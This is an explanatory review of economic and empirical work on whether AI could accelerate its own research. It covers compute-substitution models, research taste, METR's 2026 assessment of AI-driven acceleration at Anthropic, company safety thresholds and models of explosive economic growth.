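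Tadepalli's model therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research that AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost instantly, but the tasks left to people hold up the research. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same computing power over more and more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows. Research never becomes fully automated in this model, but it can still accelerate without limit if the share left to humans shrinks quickly enough.

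Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon and the spread of task lengths in its tests. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. The resulting return for capability is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, while the return for efficiency is 1.07. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion.

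The capability estimate may be too high because it assumes that tasks differ only in length. On that assumption, an AI that can do a ten-hour coding task can also do any ten-hour research task, including deciding which of a team's projects to drop. This is doubtful, given the earlier evidence that AI does best on work it can check. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments.

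Cunningham and colleagues study this question with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They estimate that making software about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points to a model's score. If research gets harder at the rate they assume (r = 1), progress sustains itself only if those 6.5 points also make research at least 2.7 times as productive. That requires a productivity gain of about 15% per point. They roughly estimate that the gain for recent models is 9% per point and rising. The estimate is for research that still depends on people, so it doesn't rule out an explosion after full automation.

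### The shortage of experiment compute

The main objection is that research takes chips as well as researchers. Researchers have to test their ideas for improving AI, and the computing power for those tests, called experiment compute, stays fixed in a software intelligence explosion. Even a million brilliant automated researchers might therefore spend most of their time waiting for chips.

How serious this is depends on how well labour can substitute for compute. Suppose a company combines experiment compute K and research labour L into an overall research effort F. A common assumption in economics is the Cobb-Douglas form:

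F = K^γ × L^(1−γ)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of compute. If compute and labour have equal weight, doubling labour alone multiplies research effort by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. Research effort has no ceiling as labour grows, but an explosion now requires r × (1−γ) to exceed 1. With equal weights, r must be greater than 2.

This would change the conclusion about image recognition. The estimate of 1.4 counts only researchers. If the computing power used for experiments grew at least as fast as the number of researchers, giving the two equal weight would reduce the estimate to 0.7 or less, and progress would slow down.

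In the stricter case, labour and compute can hardly replace each other. Economists write this with an extra number, ρ, which is below zero:

F = (γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

As labour grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero and research effort approaches a ceiling set by the chips. If a company starts with one unit each of labour and chips, weighted equally, the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ) times its original effort. The multiple is 32 when ρ is −0.2, 4 when ρ is −0.5 and 2 when ρ is −1. Davidson similarly writes in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that an unlimited supply of godlike AIs would speed up software progress only about 30-fold when ρ is −0.2.

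A ceiling rules out endless acceleration on fixed hardware, but its height matters a great deal. A 30-fold speed-up would fit a month of progress into a day, at least until ideas became much harder to find, while a twofold speed-up would be smaller than many ordinary changes in a company's budget. In a passage that Davidson quotes, Epoch AI raised the compute objection but acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate of how strongly the two inputs depend on each other.

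### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well compute substitutes for labour in AI research. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. The more compute per employee companies buy in response to such a change, the better a substitute for labour it must be.

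Whitfill and Wu measure how easily labour and compute can replace each other with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in compute per employee when the relative price of labour rises by 1%. If it is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough for an intelligence explosion to be possible. If it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. In that case even a fixed team of humans could have set one off, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

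They got an elasticity of 2.58 when they counted all research compute alike, which would allow an explosion. They then assumed that progress depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even as compute became cheaper. On this assumption the elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

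The data can't show which assumption is right, and Whitfill and Wu list serious weaknesses in the data. They had no direct figures for most companies' research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute that year on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Different definitions may explain part of the discrepancy. A constant error would not affect the elasticities, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

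### Can small experiments replace large ones?

The disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's estimates reflects uncertainty about how large an experiment has to be to be informative. Eth and Davidson argue that better software reduces the compute that experiments need. If a researcher could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. But researchers may learn little from those experiments about the best models if those models are vastly larger, and companies may use every efficiency gain to make their largest models larger still.

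Some evidence suggests that small experiments can reveal a lot about large models. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers could also catch errors before an experiment starts, stop it once the result is clear, and compare that result with every earlier one. They could move to work that needs few chips, such as improving the tools around a model.

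Josephson is less optimistic, having found in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and validate. A commenter replied that researchers originally discovered three of the biggest advances, including the Transformer design behind modern language models, in tiny experiments. Each took about an hour on one modern chip, or roughly one ten-millionth of the compute used in a leading training run. On this view, a small experiment doesn't need to show an idea's full benefit if careful analysis can predict it.

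The reply is persuasive about finding ideas but less so about choosing among them. The Transformer's success in a small test doesn't show how many other ideas looked as good in small tests and failed in large ones. Large experiments are partly a way to identify the ideas that fail at scale.

Another version of the objection is that some algorithmic improvements may help only with more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress in the main phase of training has been about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme case, AI researchers could invent excellent algorithms but have to wait for enough chips to benefit from them. However, researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they knew that larger models were coming. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to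 look for methods that work at a fixed size.

### Why research taste could decide the outcome

Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100 experiments a month, and five of those experiments lead to useful improvements. Once AI writes all the code in minutes, writing it ten times faster doesn't let the company run more experiments. But if better judgment about which experiments to run raises the number of useful results from five to ten, the company makes progress twice as fast on the same chips.

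For this reason the AI Futures Project expects taste to drive any explosion. It asks whether improvements in taste alone could make each doubling of AI's boost to research come faster than the last, which it calls a "taste-only singularity". The answer depends on how much more a top researcher gets from an experiment than a median researcher does, how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

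In the December 2025 version of the model, with every setting at its median, each doubling took 20% longer than the last, as it would in the simpler model with an r of about 0.8. Doublings got faster in 38% of simulations. In 17% of simulations, they sped up at least as much as in the group's earlier model for *AI 2027*, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, equivalent to an r of about 2.

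The AI Futures Project attributes most of the difference between the two models to a lower estimate of how quickly taste improves. It based the new estimate on how fast AI has moved from weak to strong human performance in various other skills. But taste might improve more slowly than those skills if good feedback on it is scarce. The estimate also has to extend beyond the level of the best human researchers, where nobody has data.

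This calculation leaves out new chips and further gains in coding, both of which the full model includes, so a slowdown in it would not mean that AI progress had stopped.

### Training time and the limits of software

The main training run for a leading model can last for months. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because a company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 75% as long as the one before, any number of runs fit into eight months. If each takes 90% as long, they fit into 20 months. But efficiency gains used to shorten runs can't also be used to improve models, so r has to be high enough to allow both.

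Any explosion would also eventually stop, because a fixed set of chips can support only so much intelligence. Eth and Davidson doubt that this limit lies just above human level. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood. In early 2025, developers were already using nearly 10^26 operations to train the largest models. If the brain estimate is roughly right, AI training could become about a hundred times more efficient before it matched human learning.

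In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated how far software could improve by interviewing people about possible gains beyond the efficiency of the brain and having others review the results. In a discussion of the paper, one author conceded that the uncertainty about these limits is far wider than their simulations assumed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. Estimates of the size of an explosion therefore deserve even less confidence than estimates of whether one would start.

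Cunningham and colleagues describe how an acceleration could end much sooner. AI might greatly improve one part of the process and leave another unchanged. If two necessary steps each use half of the computation, eliminating the computation in one only doubles overall efficiency. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Progress might therefore come in spurts, each lasting until the neglected part accounts for most of the computation.

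An acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become much better at improving algorithms, where a program can check the results, while its other abilities advance at an ordinary pace. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration in all abilities.

### Why experts can see the same evidence and disagree

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, brought together researchers from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss automated AI research. Toner and colleagues published the findings in January 2026. The participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for, but differed widely on how likely it was. They often misunderstood each other because they pictured automation working in different ways.

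Toner and colleagues describe four such scenarios. In one, AI makes research 10 times, then 100 times, then 1,000 times as productive, and each gain helps to remove the next obstacle. In another, AI takes over more and more of the research, but new ideas get harder to find too quickly, so progress levels off. In a third, some tasks are hard to automate and slow down everything else. In the last, progress may be very rapid, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

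People with different expectations about AI progress can explain the same observation differently. In 2025, AI systems struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that AI would soon catch up. Similarly, when AI automates more research tasks, one person could see the start of an intelligence explosion, while another could think that AI is finishing the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, and that progress will soon stall.

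When a bottleneck hasn't appeared, it can be reasonable to think either that it doesn't exist or that research isn't yet fast enough to reach it. Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be difficult to detect an explosion in advance or to rule one out. They still want companies to share more data, and some observations would help distinguish between the competing views. For instance, if human researchers keep moving to new tasks that AI can't do, that would support the idea that automation creates new human work.

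Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on weaker data than most people realise and that experiments would now help most. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and measure the results. As a cheaper substitute, companies could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

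Even good answers might not settle the question of compute, because the effects of small changes are a poor guide to the effects of enormous ones. With equal weights on labour and compute, and with compute held fixed, doubling the number of researchers would multiply research effort by 1.41 in the Cobb-Douglas case and by 1.40 with ρ at −0.2. But adding more researchers could raise effort without limit in the Cobb-Douglas case, and by no more than 32-fold with ρ at −0.2.

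## How much AI was speeding up AI research in 2026

Models of AI self-improvement need figures that only AI companies have, such as how much more work researchers do with AI and how much computing power their experiments use. In 2026 Anthropic opened many of its records to METR, which called the access unprecedented. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

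### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The benchmark data included scores for unreleased Anthropic models, but METR neither asked for nor received access to try those models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

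Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. Anthropic could refuse requests for information, and midway through the work it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

The bigger limitation is that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details "could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, readers can't see key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

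METR also has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, since it needs their permission for studies like this one. But its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement), so its expectations are less likely to have biased the result.

### Twice the earlier rate

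Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026).

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

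That interval covers errors in each model's score but, as Brinsa explains, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. Those assumptions matter because such an index has no natural unit. If a model's score on a test rises from 80% to 90%, the size of the improvement depends on how hard the extra questions were. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about the spread of difficulty, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The public benchmark evidence is therefore compatible with hardly any acceleration.

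When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Newer, unreleased models make the acceleration look more like a lasting change. They make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Mowshowitz says one could argue this from public models alone. Anthropic's documents for two other models had already given acceleration estimates of at least 1.5 and about 1.7.

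All of these figures are for tasks that a program or a language model can grade. METR warned that progress on messier work might not have accelerated as much, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in AI progress by October 2026. If the rate of progress had doubled, then without AI's contribution it would have been about 1.2 times the earlier rate. METR had no decisive evidence for the 80% figure, and EconoTimes notes that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest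 factor.

Progress can speed up without AI doing more of the research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which are trained with a new method to work through a problem at length before they answer. METR similarly thought that factors other than AI played a large part in Anthropic's gains in late 2025.

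METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. But experiments need computing power too, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand it. When AI helps researchers test more ideas, they need more chips to test them on. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

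labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If both inputs grow by the same factor, compute accounts for 45% of the extra progress (measured in logarithms). Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration would then be less than half.

This objection depends on Anthropic having acted on the incentive. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers faster, the extra compute was partly an effect of AI. The faster researchers would have had to wait without the extra chips, and many of those chips would have been less useful without the faster researchers, so any split of the credit between AI and compute is somewhat arbitrary. The split still matters for policy, because Tadepalli's account strengthens the case for regulating research compute.

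### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have made its researchers much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more in three steps. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

The first step is to separate software from training compute, since overall capability depends on both. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, so software had to supply all of the extra progress. If software used to provide half of all progress, and the old rate was 1, then software and compute each contributed 0.5. To reach a total of 2 with compute still at 0.5, software has to contribute 1.5, three times as much as before. If software used to provide two-thirds of all progress, it has to advance 2.5 times as fast. Cotra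 gives the same range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

The second step separates research labour from the compute used in experiments. Cotra assumes the Cobb-Douglas form with equal weights, so software progress rises with the square root of labour. She also assumes that experiment compute grew no faster than before. Under these assumptions, labour has to increase four to nine times for software to advance two to three times as fast.

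The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. At double speed, researchers use up two years' worth of easy improvements in a year, while the human workforce keeps growing at roughly its old rate. So the help from AI has to keep increasing to hold progress at its new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months, AI would have to be speeding up labour about tenfold, though the figure could be substantially higher or lower.

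The result is very sensitive to the starting figure. The table applies the first two steps to METR's central estimate and to the two values that would not have surprised METR. The ranges assume that software provided between half and two-thirds of earlier progress.

| Overall progress, compared with before | Software progress needed | Research labour needed, before allowing for harder ideas |
|---|---|---|
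| 1.3 times | 1.45 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

If labour is given Tadepalli's exponent of 0.55, making software advance two to three times as fast would take 3.5 to 7.4 times the labour, instead of four to nine times. Faster growth in experiment compute would reduce the labour needed further. If labour and experiment compute had both grown 2.5-fold, software could advance 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's tenfold estimate and Tadepalli's objection therefore can't both be fully right.

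A tenfold speed-up is also worth more than a tenfold increase in staff, because people working in parallel duplicate effort. Cotra describes the researchers as living through ten days for every day that passes outside, with all their thinking, reading and typing sped up. She doubts Anthropic could have matched this by hiring any number of people.

### Asking the staff

Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff report a similar figure. In informal Slack polls, answered with emoji reactions, their average estimate in October was that Anthropic's best internal model sped up their own work about 12-fold. But Brinsa reports that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Staff who feel faster may also be spending the extra time on work that contributes little to developing the next model.

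Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a better survey, which would favour employees who had thought carefully about the question over a representative sample and adjust for low-value tasks that people do only because AI has made them easy. METR (2026) partly accounted for low-value tasks in its survey of AI use by asking separately about speed and about the value of what people produced. METR still found surveys flawed, mainly because people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions.

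A safety case can also rely too heavily on a small survey. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but thought the report had not adequately supported it. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating it.

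Counting output avoids some of these problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. The inference assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025. This is a big assumption, because AI makes it easy to write long programs and to build things nobody would have bothered with before. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's conclusion.

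### Controlled experiments

Randomized experiments should answer questions about AI's effect on productivity that surveys can't, but AI has become too useful for the simplest design to work well. METR's first experiment, with data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. METR began a larger experiment that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) why they don't trust its results.

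Many developers refused to take part in METR's experiment because they did not want to work without AI. The experiment would understate AI's benefit if the developers who gained most from it stayed away. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered. It could not reliably measure how long developers spent on each task when they ran several AI agents at once. After talking to participants, METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than it had in 2025.

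METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used a newer design in which no one had to give up AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

The 1.8 figure compares one AI with another, so it isn't directly comparable to the staff's figure of 12, which compares working with AI to working without it. In principle, METR could chain such comparisons by multiplying the gains from each model to the next. But the gains would have to hold on the same kind of task throughout, and this pilot covered only one task, with an easily measured result.

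### Running out of tasks to measure

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, was once the simplest way to follow AI progress from outside. But to estimate it, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks.

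A lower bound is of little use for detecting acceleration, because true horizons of 17 and 100 hours would both satisfy it. New tasks are slow to make because confirming that one takes 100 hours requires a skilled person to spend two and a half working weeks on it, and a reliable estimate needs many such tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

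Models have saturated other tests even faster. In CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly saturated the test fifteen months later. Scores on the benchmarks behind AECI are also approaching their maximum, which makes METR's estimate of 1.9 harder to update.

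Even a precise time horizon would not measure how much AI speeds up research. It describes the length of tasks an AI can finish alone, and an AI that can only finish short tasks might still save a researcher most of a day by doing dozens of them.

### The thresholds companies set

AI companies' safety policies contain their own milestones for automated research. Anthropic's has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, it has two conditions:

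- Anthropic observes or expects progress "twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate" before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is "plausibly attributable to AI automating AI R&D", not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version's central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

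In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then. In November, Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had crossed it.

That conclusion is reasonable but not certain. The policy compares progress with the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much, but METR compared it with an average over nineteen months in which Anthropic may have been unusually slow. Tadepalli's argument about research compute would also weaken the case that the second condition was met, because the policy excludes acceleration from inputs other than AI.

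At the start of November, Anthropic stated in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic could do this without accepting that its existing models had crossed the threshold because the policy counts expected progress.

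In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set different thresholds for AI's effect on AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had a "High" level for a model that helped its researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. The "Critical" level required either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had one threshold for AI that had substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates, and another for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost.

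Fivefold progress would be much harder to reach than twofold. On Cotra's first two assumptions, it would require software to advance seven to nine times as fast as before, which would take roughly 50 to 80 times the research labour. A forecast that an AI company will "cross its threshold for automated research" can therefore refer to very different events at Anthropic and OpenAI.

### From uplift to full automation

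Anthropic's threshold is about speed, so the company could meet it while people still make the important decisions. Measuring uplift, or how much would be lost without the AI, doesn't establish what the AI could do without people.

If Cotra's tenfold figure is right, and labour and experiment compute have equal weights, Anthropic's researchers would make software progress at about 32% of the current rate without AI (1 divided by the square root of 10). The company would reach parity, in Cotra's sense, once AI alone could sustain more than 32%. A tenfold uplift doesn't show whether the company has reached parity, because AI alone might sustain 50% of the current rate or make no progress at all.

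METR's evidence suggests that AI would not have made much progress on AI research without people in October 2026. Chan and Huamani quote its finding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions could come soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis, so outsiders can't judge whether METR looked at the obstacles most likely to matter once people do less of the work.

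The public figures are least informative about research taste, because AECI, time horizons and METR's pilot all rely mainly on tasks whose results are easy to check. A more direct test would remove the people from one of two similar research projects and compare the projects' progress.

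## Automating science and the wider economy

An AI company could automate its research without changing most people's lives much, because food, houses and medicines come from the rest of the economy. Some forecasters expect the largest effects there to come from AI that takes over science and technology, and others from AI that takes over ordinary jobs. Which group is right also affects how much warning everyone would get, because millions of people would notice if AI took over their jobs.

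### PASTA

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky coined the term PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) for AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. It could be one system or many working together. PASTA is broader than automated AI research because it includes fields such as chemistry and medicine, but narrower than AGI because the AI would not have to teach children or argue in court.

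The word "all" is a problem in this definition, as it is in others. Suppose AI reads every paper, designs every experiment and interprets every result, but people still prepare the samples. This would not literally count as PASTA, but science would still speed up enormously if those people could prepare samples for ten times as many experiments.

In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI*, Karnofsky estimated the chance of something like PASTA at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. He doubted that it would feel close before it arrived, because AI does not advance in the order a student does, from school exams to a doctorate.

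### Why automating ideas could accelerate growth

For most of history, a larger population produced more ideas, those ideas raised output, and higher output supported a larger population. This loop accelerated growth over thousands of years. It broke when people in richer societies began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer produced many extra inventors. AI could restore the loop, because a company can spend extra output on chips and run more AI researchers on them.

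MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use a standard equation for how research effort S raises the level of technology A:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75 to allow for duplicated work, and β at 2.4 to allow for ideas getting harder to find. When these forces balance, technology grows steadily at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. Human research effort has grown by about 4% a year, which gives 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. If AI made research effort grow much faster than 4% a year, technology would advance much faster too.

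PASTA would not necessarily do this, because it could arrive gradually. Researchers already leave most of their calculations to computers, and a scientist from 1900 might think machines now do nearly all of science. By Amdahl's law, going from 90% automation to 99% makes research ten times as fast. If that step took 50 years, it would add about 4.7% a year to research effort, and technology would advance roughly twice as fast as it does now. If it took five years, it would add 58% a year. Forecasters therefore need to estimate how long the last part of automation will take, as well as when PASTA will arrive.

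### How one slow step limits the whole

Suppose a chemist's project takes 100 days, with 90 days of reading, planning and analysis and 10 days of waiting for a reaction. If AI makes the desk work 100 times as fast, that work takes 0.9 days instead of 90. The whole project then takes 10.9 days, so it is only about nine times as fast.

Faster AI would hardly help after that. If the desk work became another ten times as fast, the project would still take 10.1 days. If the chemist instead halved the reaction time, the project would take 5.9 days, 17 times as fast as at the start.

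The economist Charles Jones calls such steps weak links. The idea draws on Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. People still have to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion almost instantly.

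American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that included electrification, the car, antibiotics and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) suggests these inventions may all have been necessary just to sustain that rate. This is a good reason to doubt that another useful technology will raise the growth rate. It is weaker evidence about AI that could do every kind of work, since none of the earlier inventions could.

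### What free software would be worth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much output would rise if machines did some set of tasks infinitely well. If those tasks make up a share s of the economy, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. If σ is below 1, total output stays finite no matter how well machines do some of the tasks.

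| Work that AI does infinitely well | Share of the economy | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

A gain of 19% is small for AI that does everything an office worker can do. One reason is that the calculation holds all other work fixed, as if the displaced office workers stopped working. If they all took up physical work and did it as well as the people already there, doubling the physical workforce, the same model would give a gain of about 48%. That gain would still be one-off and take years to arrive.

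Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, with machines gradually taking over tasks in both production and research. If machines improve at the rate they have across American private business, growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. (An infinite income can't happen, of course. It means that growth would continue to accelerate until something outside the model stopped it.)

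These dates depend on a fragile estimate of how quickly machines took over tasks in the past. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each sector and estimate when machines began doing them. The estimates imply that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

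The paper is a preliminary draft, and its results have changed between versions. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites a projection that output would be 4% higher by 2040, with any explosion detectable only after 2100. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) cites a fastest scenario with 13% growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor considers even this too slow and expects at least 30% by then, arguing that automation will happen earlier than Jones considers.

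Much of the disagreement is about how quickly the remaining weak links will disappear. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the arguments and concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is about as likely as not if AI automates nearly everything. Many of the objections it considers hold only if σ is small. Past data can help estimate σ for the tasks people do now, but they are a poor guide to how firms would reorganise if cognitive work cost almost nothing.

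### When fields of research feed one another

The models of AI research in earlier sections mostly held the number and quality of chips fixed. In the wider economy, AI could also improve the chips and generate money to buy more of them.

Suppose that doubling the total effort ever spent on software research makes software 1.62 times as efficient, and doubling the total effort ever spent on chip research makes chips 1.41 times as good. The software figure corresponds to r = 0.7, at which software progress on its own slows down. Better software and better chips both increase the number of AI researchers each chip can run, so doubling effort in both fields multiplies the AI workforce by 1.62 × 1.41, or about 2.3. Because the workforce more than doubles, progress accelerates, which would not happen with either field alone. The example ignores the time it takes to manufacture new chips.

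*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models many such links between fields and adds a second loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. A simple simulation based on trends in AI progress assumes that software research is fully automated but only 5% of the work in other sectors is. In that simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years.

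That result contrasts sharply with Jones and Tonetti's, where even the fast case takes until nearly 2060. Their fast case assumes that the whole economy will automate at the computer industry's past pace, while Davidson and colleagues start from the much faster recent progress of AI. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if machines take over new tasks quickly enough. The speed at which AI spreads to tasks outside software is therefore worth forecasting separately.

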